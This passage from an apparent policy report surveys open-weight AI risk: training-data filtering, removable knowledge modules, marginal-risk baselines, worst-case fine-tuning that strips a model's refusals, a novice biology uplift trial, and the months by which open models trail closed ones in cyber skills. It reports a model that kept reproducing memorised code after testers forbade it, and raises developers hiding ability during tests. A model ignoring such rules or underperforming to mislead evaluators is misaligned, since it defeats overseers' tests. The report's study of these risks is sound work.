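O'Brien and colleagues think this gap matters less than it seems, because a person who can find the right passage can read it without a model's help. That argument is reasonable for questions that one paragraph can answer, but weaker for a more capable model that could combine twenty papers into a working plan, a case the experiment didn't test.

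Filtering also does not work on every kind of harm. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests, which don't depend on specific knowledge. Cyberattack skills may also be hard to filter, because a model that writes and debugs code well has already learned much of what it needs to find flaws in code.

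Filtering makes a model less capable in the subject it removes. A filtered model would be less help to a vaccine researcher who needs to know how viruses spread. The researchers also warn that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard tests miss. Their models were small, weren't trained to hold a conversation, and weren't competitive with other open models of their size.

Few outside the large companies can afford to repeat the experiment at a larger scale. EleutherAI's Stella Biderman told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI and Anthropic could "absolutely" do this kind of filtering but keep their training details secret. OpenAI has hinted that it filtered some of the data for its open-weight model and the closed model GPT-4o. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) still found little research on safety tools designed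 for open weights, and listed 16 unsolved problems.

### Knowledge in removable modules

Filtering produces one model with one set of abilities, so a developer who wanted to offer advanced virology only to a vetted laboratory would have to train a second model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get both versions from a single training run. They developed the method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), at the technology company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic.

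GRAM adds a small group of artificial neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, for example, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict what comes next. But the training software mainly adjusts the module, and freezes the general weights some or all of the time. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in the module, and deleting the module removes that knowledge. While the model trains on ordinary text, the software occasionally switches on a random module so the model works well whichever modules are present later.

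The researchers first trained a small model on children's stories, from which a topic such as aliens could be removed on demand. They then trained a model with 800 million weights on web text, code and scientific papers, plus four sensitive subjects that each made up about 0.25 percent of the data: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of code. Deleting a module removed the corresponding ability nearly as well as filtering the training data did, with almost no loss in general performance.

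Fine-tuning on malicious data brought back little of what GRAM had removed, but it brought back nearly all the knowledge that a third method, MaxEnt, had tried to erase from a finished model.

GRAM has two practical advantages over filtering. One training run with four modules yields 16 possible models, since developers can keep or delete each module. GRAM also works better with poorly labelled data. When the researchers removed the labels from half the training data, it isolated the sensitive subjects better than filtering did, because unlabelled virology text still tended to train the virology module more than the others.

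A developer could use this to publish the weights without the virology module and offer the complete model to vetted laboratories from its own servers. That would let a regulator judge a model's cybersecurity and biology skills separately. In his July reply to the open letter, Amodei cited this research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

No developer could rely on GRAM yet. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company hasn't used it in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion weights, compared with 320 billion for GLM-5.3. Encouragingly, as the models grew, those without the virology module fell further behind comparable models trained on everything, but the larger ones still knew more virology than the smaller ones. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text,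 and they haven't worked out how to teach a GRAM model to follow instructions. Some dual-use skills may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

A model without its virology module could presumably still use a paper that someone pasted into the prompt, just as filtered models could. Deleting a cybersecurity module would take the skill from defenders as well as attackers.

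### How much control closed developers really have

Supporters of open weights can object that this comparison makes closed models look safer than they are. When the nonprofit FAR.AI tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, it discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks, The Next Web reports. Universal jailbreaks work across many kinds of forbidden request. Anthropic acknowledges that a determined attacker may get past its safeguards too, because refusals and filters don't change what the model knows. A closed developer can block a jailbreak after discovering it, but an attacker who has found one will try to keep it secret.

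Closed weights are also files that someone could steal. The thief would get everything that someone who downloads open weights gets, and could run the model without filters or monitoring. Theft is worse than publication in one respect, because it might give the model to attackers alone, while a release also gives it to defenders and lets them know that attackers have it.

Competitors can also copy a closed model's abilities through distillation, without access to its weights. Anthropic's chief executive thinks this can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They haven't proved it, and Zhipu didn't respond to a request for comment from Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*,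 2026). If they are right, anyone can now download a model with some of the abilities that OpenAI and Anthropic guard on their own services.

Other developers catch up even without theft or distillation. The UK AI Security Institute measures how far open models trail closed ones in cyber skills. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats this gap as time for defenders to act before similar skills become available without the same safeguards.

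These objections show that closed developers' control is imperfect and probably temporary, but not that it is worthless. A jailbreak gives an attacker access only until the developer notices it, and every attempt goes through servers where staff can look for it. Someone who downloads an open model keeps access permanently, and the developer can't monitor how they use it. The difference also appears in tests, though the clearest results come from Anthropic's own comparison of Claude with GLM-5.3.

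### What platforms and cloud companies can still do

After an open-weight model is released, companies that host it can still control some of its use. Many users never download the model and instead send requests to one of these companies, which can apply the same safeguards as a closed developer. Those safeguards are completely absent only for people who run the weights themselves.

Those people usually have to download the weights from somewhere, and Hugging Face can delete a model from its site or make users identify themselves before downloading it. This would stop some casual misuse, but it wouldn't affect copies that people already have or post elsewhere. Hugging Face also doesn't seem to have tried to remove every version without refusals, since there are thousands on its site.

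Cloud companies may have more power than developers over how large open models are used after release. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.3's weights alone would fill the memory of four H100 chips. A company that rents out such chips has the customer's account and payment details and can cut the customer off. A government could require it to check who its customers are.

A cloud company doesn't normally inspect what its customers compute, and an attacker can rent computing power in another country or use a stolen account. Smaller models run on hardware that people already own. Cloud companies also can't stop governments and well-funded criminal groups that buy their own chips, and these are among the attackers best able to use a capable model.

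## Marginal risk: what a release adds to existing dangers

Losing control of a model matters less if people could do the same harm without it. The risk argument therefore also depends on marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to existing dangers.

In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) found little rigorous evidence at the time that open models increase risk relative to closed models, or to older technologies such as search engines. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed this comparison into a method for assessing deliberate misuse. The method doesn't cover scenarios in which an AI takes control.

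Marginal risk is the risk with the release minus the risk at some baseline, and the choice of baseline can completely change the result. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, note that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances.

### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their six steps from computer security and tried them on two kinds of misuse: finding software flaws automatically and making sexual images of real people without their consent.

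| Step | Finding software flaws | Fake sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat: who would do what | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups target people they know, or public figures |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, and need only one flaw | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
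| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is widespread |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding this way with open models | Real victims; fine-tuned models let non-experts target a specific person |
| 5. Ease of new defence | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Nobody can stop the general models from spreading, but platforms can act against specially tailored ones |
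| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already out |

They rated the marginal risk as low for software flaws and considerable for the images. It helps to assess each threat separately. Bommasani and colleagues point out, for example, that a licensing rule for the largest models would miss image models, which need far less computing to train than large language models.

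The low rating for software flaws is out of date because open models such as GLM-5.3 can now write working exploits, which changes the fourth step. A new assessment would also have to account for what closed models and ordinary hacking tools can do in 2026, and how much defenders have gained from AI.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. For example, researchers had shown that open models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but the same information was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the studies couldn't establish an added risk by themselves, not that they were wrong. Their own method doesn't weigh risks against benefits, and it can't detect dangers that nobody has thought of.

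### One release against three baselines

Suppose that criminals try to break into hospital computer systems 1,000 times a year, and that 40 of these attempts would succeed if they used a newly released open model. The table compares that number with three baselines. All the numbers are invented.

| What the criminals would otherwise use | Successful break-ins | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
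| Search engines and ordinary hacking tools, without AI | 20 | 20 |
| The best closed model, with its safeguards | 30 | 10 |
| The best open model already available | 36 | 4 |

The release doubles the number of break-ins compared with having no AI, and raises it by a ninth compared with the existing open model. Criminals keep their old tools when a new model appears, so the effect of this release is the difference from the best tool they already have. That tool is the existing open model, so the release adds four break-ins. The comparison with no AI measures how much danger AI has added altogether.

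The closed model's figure depends on how well its safeguards work. If criminals could reliably jailbreak it, they might succeed 45 times, because the best closed models are more capable. By that comparison, the new open model would add no risk. But a closed model can be taken off the market, as two of Anthropic's were in June 2026 under government pressure, while an open release is permanent.

### The US government's review in 2024

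In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study open-weight models. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), received 332 public comments. Many organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the US Chamber of Commerce, wanted the NTIA to focus on marginal risk.

The agency published its conclusions in July 2024 as NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

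1. Open models pose more of it than closed models do.
2. Large AI models pose more of it than other technologies or smaller AI models do.
3. Future open models would add to what existing open models already allow.

In the hospital example, only the last four break-ins would meet all three conditions. These conditions are hard for supporters of a restriction to satisfy.

NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were justified or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now. Officials would collect evidence about risks, measure how long new capabilities took to spread from closed models to open ones, and prepare to restrict access if needed.

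NTIA itself described a weakness in monitoring. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so the evidence for restricting a model may arrive only after its release. A government can then use that evidence only to decide about later models.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI tried to get such evidence before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions: whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach the company's "High" danger level in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

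In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none of them. For biology, they trained it to search the web and to find errors that another OpenAI model had planted in laboratory instructions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

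They then compared the altered model with o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what someone might get by jailbreaking it. They also compared the altered model's biology scores with those of the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on three of the four in-house biology tests and one point above it on the fourth. It was generally the most capable open model in biology, though often by small margins. It also scored below o3 in cybersecurity, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. An internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss hadn't reached the "High" level, and OpenAI released it.

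The researchers didn't fine-tune the rival open models, though attackers could have, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. But the model could look safer than it was because the training sets were small, the software tools were simple, and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for real attacks. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

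A good test score doesn't show that a model would help someone cause harm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues therefore had 153 people with little laboratory experience spend eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked alone, without instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

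The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to use the internet without AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

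The AI group did better on some parts of the work. In that group, 69 percent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of the others, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

In an analysis designed after the trial, the researchers combined the tasks and estimated that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent both with AI being no help and with it more than doubling a novice's chances.

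The trial was inconclusive because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The study compared participants who had AI with participants who had none, so it doesn't show what an open model adds to closed ones. It also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and the researchers warn against using it to estimate the worst case. Models have improved since mid-2025, and a trained biologist might get more out of them than a novice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests they needed to see the techniques as well as read about them.

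People who cite the lack of evidence for marginal risk often rely on studies that could easily have missed that risk. In 2026, Casper and colleagues still considered it unclear how much risk open models would add compared with closed ones. What a regulator does with weak evidence depends on who has the burden of proof. Weak studies favour release if supporters of a restriction must prove harm, but delay if developers must prove safety.

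### How small steps add up

In the hospital example, suppose that developers released five open models in a row and each added four successful break-ins. A regulator who compared each model with the previous one and accepted up to five additional break-ins per release would approve all five models, even though the total would double from 20 to 40. If the regulator instead compared each model with the world before AI, the second release would exceed the limit.

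The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, after the frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the warning in its discussion of open weights. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects judging open releases against earlier open releases, calling this "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". Wallace and colleagues accept that this point applies to their own study and advise developers to consider total risk as well as marginal risk.

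Comparison with existing systems works better in industries where the baseline gets safer. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the best existing ones. Each improvement raises the standard for the next system, whereas a more dangerous AI model can lower the standard for later ones. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most mature safety-critical industries set acceptable risk levels in advance and keep the baseline stable, but AI organisations don't share a baseline.

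Moving baselines also make it hard to hold anyone responsible. Under Meta's 2025 safety framework, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two models could each enable the same attack, neither would meet that condition. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five liable.

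Closed developers use similar reasoning. Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six referred to competitors' models when judging their own risk. OpenAI's policy allowed it to reduce its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, but OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the rival. Without such a promise, the least careful developer could set the standard for everyone.

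But risk doesn't have to rise with every release. Hospitals might repair enough flaws between releases to keep break-ins at 20. A comparison with the world before AI may not show this if it includes only what attackers have gained.

### When an equivalent is a download away

Supporters of open weights reply that the previous release is the right baseline because nobody can take it back. If an equally capable model is already online, blocking a new one deprives people of its benefits while attackers can still use the old one. This is a strong argument about the limits of a single restriction, but it doesn't show that the total risk is acceptable. NTIA explicitly denied that the existence of unsafe models makes releasing another one wise.

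The argument also relies on assumptions about attackers. Williams and colleagues examined them for closed developers that want to match a rival's weaker safeguards, but they apply to open releases too:

- Attackers know that the other model exists and what it can do. In practice they may choose a famous model over a more dangerous one.
- They can switch to it easily. Some may lack the hardware or skill to run it.
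- They gain nothing from using both. Two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either is alone.

Accidents are different because a model can add risk without adding any new ability. The harm from bad health advice, for example, grows with the number of users, so a second model with the same flaw can add to it.

If no equivalent model exists yet, a restriction can delay harm. Suppose another developer would publish an equally capable model three months later. In the hospital example, where the new release adds four break-ins a year, those three months would add one break-in. The value of a delay therefore depends on how quickly other developers catch up and how much harm can happen in the meantime. A regulator might tolerate one hospital break-in but would judge three months of early access to a pandemic weapon very differently.

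### What each baseline implies for a regulator

| Baseline | What a regulator would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Set a fixed limit and hold back any model that exceeds it | May block a release that changes little because equivalents are already online |
| Best closed model | Restrict open weights only where closed models' safeguards really do stop attackers | Lets open models become more dangerous whenever closed ones do |
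| Best open model | Focus on releases that would give attackers something new, and leave the rest alone | Lets small increases add up |

Developers don't always say which baseline they use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found their safety policies inconsistent on this and recommends that developers state their baseline clearly. A regulator could require them to do so even before deciding which baseline is best.

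*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from Concordia AI and Zhipu, is the most detailed attempt to apply marginal risk to open releases. It recommends the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standardised tests for models level with the closed frontier, and lighter checks for those well below it. This keeps costs down for small developers, but a flaw is that an open model with the same dangerous skill moves into a lighter category as closed models improve.

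General test scores can lead regulators to underestimate specific dangers. GLM-5.3 can write exploits, but it trails the best closed models by so much on Artificial Analysis's index that a regulator who looked only at that index would have given it light checks. Regulators would have to compare models separately on each dangerous skill.

Tse and colleagues include protections against both problems. They measure capabilities in the fields where misuse is most dangerous and would suspend any release that crosses fixed "red lines". They also want developers to periodically review whether a series of small increases has changed what is safe to release.

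A regulator could combine a fixed limit with a comparison to other open models, as OpenAI's two questions about gpt-oss did. Holding back a model that exceeded the limit could prevent harm if nothing equivalent were available, but it would achieve much less if attackers already had an equivalent. The regulator would then have to reduce the danger in other ways. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the examples of screening orders for synthetic DNA and preparing for cyberattacks.

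## How far open models trail closed ones

Holding back one open model delays harm only until another open model can do the same thing. New skills have usually appeared in closed models first, so researchers measure how fast they reach open models by the capability lag, which is the time between the release of a closed model and that of an open-weight model that matches it. They test an open model on a set of tasks, find the earliest closed model that did about as well, and count the months between the two releases.

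The lag matters to policy because it gives defenders time to prepare. Security teams can use a closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same capability in an open model without the closed model's safeguards.

### The UK study of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber skills since 2023 but did not publish an analysis of open models' lag until July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

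The first test had 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a specific skill such as attacking a website, breaking encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 need one to three years in security, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than that. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens in each.

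GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro matched the older Claude Opus 4.5.

The second test, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best closed models at hacking.

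AISI reports a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, based on release dates. Zhipu released the model on June 16, 2026, four months after Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and just under seven months after Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The two ends of the range come from different tests, so it isn't a margin of error around one estimate. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months.

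The open models were also cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though more attempts won't help if the attack includes a step the model can never do.

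AISI trusts the network result less than the other because it is based on few simulations. A model might stall because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan, and the test doesn't show which. The simulated network also had no one defending it, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. But AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned that the result didn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April.

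### The American assessments

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills as equal to Opus 4.6's, again a lag of four months. It estimated that GLM-5.2's general ability matched that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months.

CAISI combines many benchmarks with a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability score, *a*, and each task a difficulty score, *d*, and chooses the scores that best fit the results. On the scale in its charts, a model's chance of solving a task is

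p = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a) / 400))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A model 400 points better has ten times the odds of success, so it succeeds 91 percent of the time.

Open models can be much less capable than closed ones even when the lag between them is short. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models write exploits for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the available credit. Mythos Preview, announced ten weeks before GLM-5.2's release, earned 57 percent.

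AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, a few days before Moonshot planned to publish its weights. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2 in the same assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In the network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result on ExploitBench, which is running code of the attacker's choice. The best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

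But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to do this, and a later version succeeded in six of ten attempts, The Decoder reports. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, and Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by July 27. Open models thus went from no completed attacks to one in less than four months, but they still couldn't complete the attack reliably. The institutes didn't state a lag in months for Kimi K3 and called their results preliminary because they had run only a few tests.

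### What GLM-5.3 changed

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Its page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, gives these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 78.1% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: writing exploits | 24.4% | 54.4% | 40.0% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved in two hours, out of 869 | 29 | 105 | 80 | 181 | 216 |
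| ExploitGym: tasks solved in six hours | 39 | 130 | 120 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 showed no lag behind closed models on CyberGym, but it solved fewer than half as many ExploitGym tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhipu built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every improvement to further training, which included practice on cyber tasks. A developer can therefore more than double a model's exploit score within about two months without training a new model from scratch.

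In Anthropic's September 29 report, Fasano and colleagues found GLM-5.3 about level with Mythos Preview. They concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious users can do, but acknowledged that defenders can benefit from the model too.

Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 independently and at first got a very different result, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The model scored 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The testers found from the logs that it had submitted nothing for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that controlled how the test software handled the model's reasoning, such as whether the software passed earlier reasoning back to the model. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34, ahead of 5.22 for Opus 4.8 and 3.37 for GLM-5.2.

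In the corrected test, GLM-5.3 reached the top level of exploit on eight flaws, Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none. All 41 tasks cost about $680 to run. Four weeks earlier, the same institute had reported that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open models only to a limited extent. The institute had tested GLM-5.2, although Zhipu had already published that model's successor.

The Japanese score equals 52 percent. Zhipu reported 54 percent and CAISI about 61 percent, but CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task. CAISI had earlier measured 57 percent for Mythos Preview, which is within the range of these scores. The test conditions differed, but for this one skill the scores support Anthropic's comparison and put GLM-5.3 less than five months behind Mythos Preview.

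Broader tests show a longer lag. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 attack scenarios, each requiring several dependent steps. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that closed models began to make this kind of progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that GLM-5.3 matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index.

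| Open model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, network attack | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, general ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | ExploitBench | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Under 5 months |
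| GLM-5.3 | Irregular, attack scenarios | GPT-5.2 and later models | Up to 8 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, cyber index | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months |

Estimates of the general lag vary too. Epoch AI's average for 2026 is about four months, shorter than its figure for cyber skills, while CAISI found the general lag to be longer than the cyber lag. In June, David Sacks put America's lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers might have much better models they haven't released, a possibility that tests of published models can't rule out.

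### When a matching score misleads

Easy tests make the lag look too short. If two models both score near the maximum, the test can't show how much better one of them is. Epoch AI found that this had hidden Mythos Preview's advantage over GPT-5.5 in writing exploits until harder benchmarks appeared. CAISI's results show the same problem. GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent on graduate-level science questions, against 93 percent for Mythos Preview, but only 42 percent on rewriting programs in other programming languages, against Mythos Preview's 80 percent.

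GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private so developers couldn't train on it. Zhipu had described the model's coding as roughly between that of two newer models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, based on standard benchmarks.

Models may also score higher by recalling code from their training data. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model often reproduced the original code from memory, which could help it spot what had changed. This contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, and GLM-5.3 kept doing it even after the testers forbade it. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so this inflates scores for both open and closed models and doesn't necessarily shorten the measured lag. ExploitBench has a similar weakness because it tests known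 flaws, and explanations and exploits for them may be in a model's training data.

A good ExploitBench score doesn't mean a model can take over a real computer. The benchmark runs Chrome's JavaScript engine by itself, whereas the full browser confines the engine so that an intruder who controls it still can't reach the rest of the machine. The benchmark also starts from flaws that other people have found.

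Testers can also underestimate an open model. If the Japanese testers had published their first score, readers would have thought GLM-5.3 was worse than its predecessor. The institute warned that a failed test doesn't prove a skill is absent, according to 日本時事新聞. Attackers can change the tools and settings around an open model as often as they like. So a regulator should treat a lag measured in one quick test as an upper limit on the preparation time, unless the testers have tried hard to make the open model succeed.

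### Biology and distillation

AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other subjects. No comparable series of tests has measured the lag in dangerous biology. The closest evidence is OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with its closed model o3, made at a single point in time, so it doesn't measure how quickly open models catch up.

The lag may be different in biology. Developers can keep an open model behind in biology by filtering its training data, which is harder to do for hacking skills. Models also learn hacking better through practice, because a computer can check within seconds whether an exploit runs, while someone has to test biological advice in a laboratory. But a lag of the same length would help defenders less in biology, because a software company can send out an update in days, while a vaccine takes much longer to develop and give to people.

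Distillation may explain part of the short lag, because competitors can train on the answers of each new closed model. Graphistry suspects Zhipu did this with GLM-5.2, which Axios notes would help explain why Chinese models have closed the gap so quickly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness on the hardest exploits. Both could be true, because a distilled model might learn what the original does often but not the rare skills that the original's safeguards keep out of its answers.

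If open models were catching up mainly through distillation, closed developers could lengthen the lag by giving fewer people access to their strongest models. GLM-5.3 casts some doubt on this, because Zhipu reached an ExploitBench score similar to Mythos Preview's in under five months, even though Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected users. Zhipu says it trained the model on cyber tasks, which could also explain the score, but this doesn't rule out copying from other models.

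### What fits into four months

Anthropic used its lead over open models for Project Glasswing, which gave trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. This is the best evidence that a lead of a few months can be useful. But IAPS says the project was at first limited to a few major technology companies, and organisations without access had less time to prepare, or none.

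After someone finds a flaw, someone also has to confirm it and write and publish a repair, and then every user has to install the update. Suppose a security team got Mythos Preview on the day of its announcement, found a flaw within a month, and waited another month for the repair. Users of the flawed software would then have had less than three months to install the update before Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights. That is plenty of time for a browser that updates itself, but it may be too little for a hospital device that only the manufacturer can update.

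Late updates matter because, as Anthropic points out, much of the real-world harm comes from public flaws that some users haven't patched. AI also makes waiting more dangerous, since Mythos Preview can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit in hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Once attackers have a similar model, they can use any patch that defenders published during the four months to work out the flaw it fixes and attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

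Four months is enough for an organisation to list its systems, turn on automatic updates and disconnect machines that don't need to be on the internet. Replacing old equipment or rewriting insecure software usually takes longer. AISI's advice is therefore modest, repeating the British government's recommendation to invest in basic security and use AI for defence.

Governments can't plan for a lag if they discover it too late. CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17, a month after Zhipu published the weights. By then, the four-month lag behind Opus 4.6 had already passed. Just Security calls American testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic" and reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but the results stalled inside the government. The Kimi K3 assessment came out faster, a week after the model's launch and four days before the planned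 release of its weights.

### If the lag reaches zero

A law could exempt open models that are at least six months behind the best closed ones. GLM-5.3 would qualify on Epoch AI's cyber index but not on ExploitBench, and it would be ahead on CyberGym. Developers would have a reason to choose the test that suits them, or to hide some of their model's ability during testing. The regulator would have to specify the tests and replace them as models reached the maximum score.

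The lag can also shrink without open models becoming more dangerous. If closed developers postponed their next releases, open models would catch up with the closed models already on the market, and an open model could lose its exemption because of its competitors' decision.

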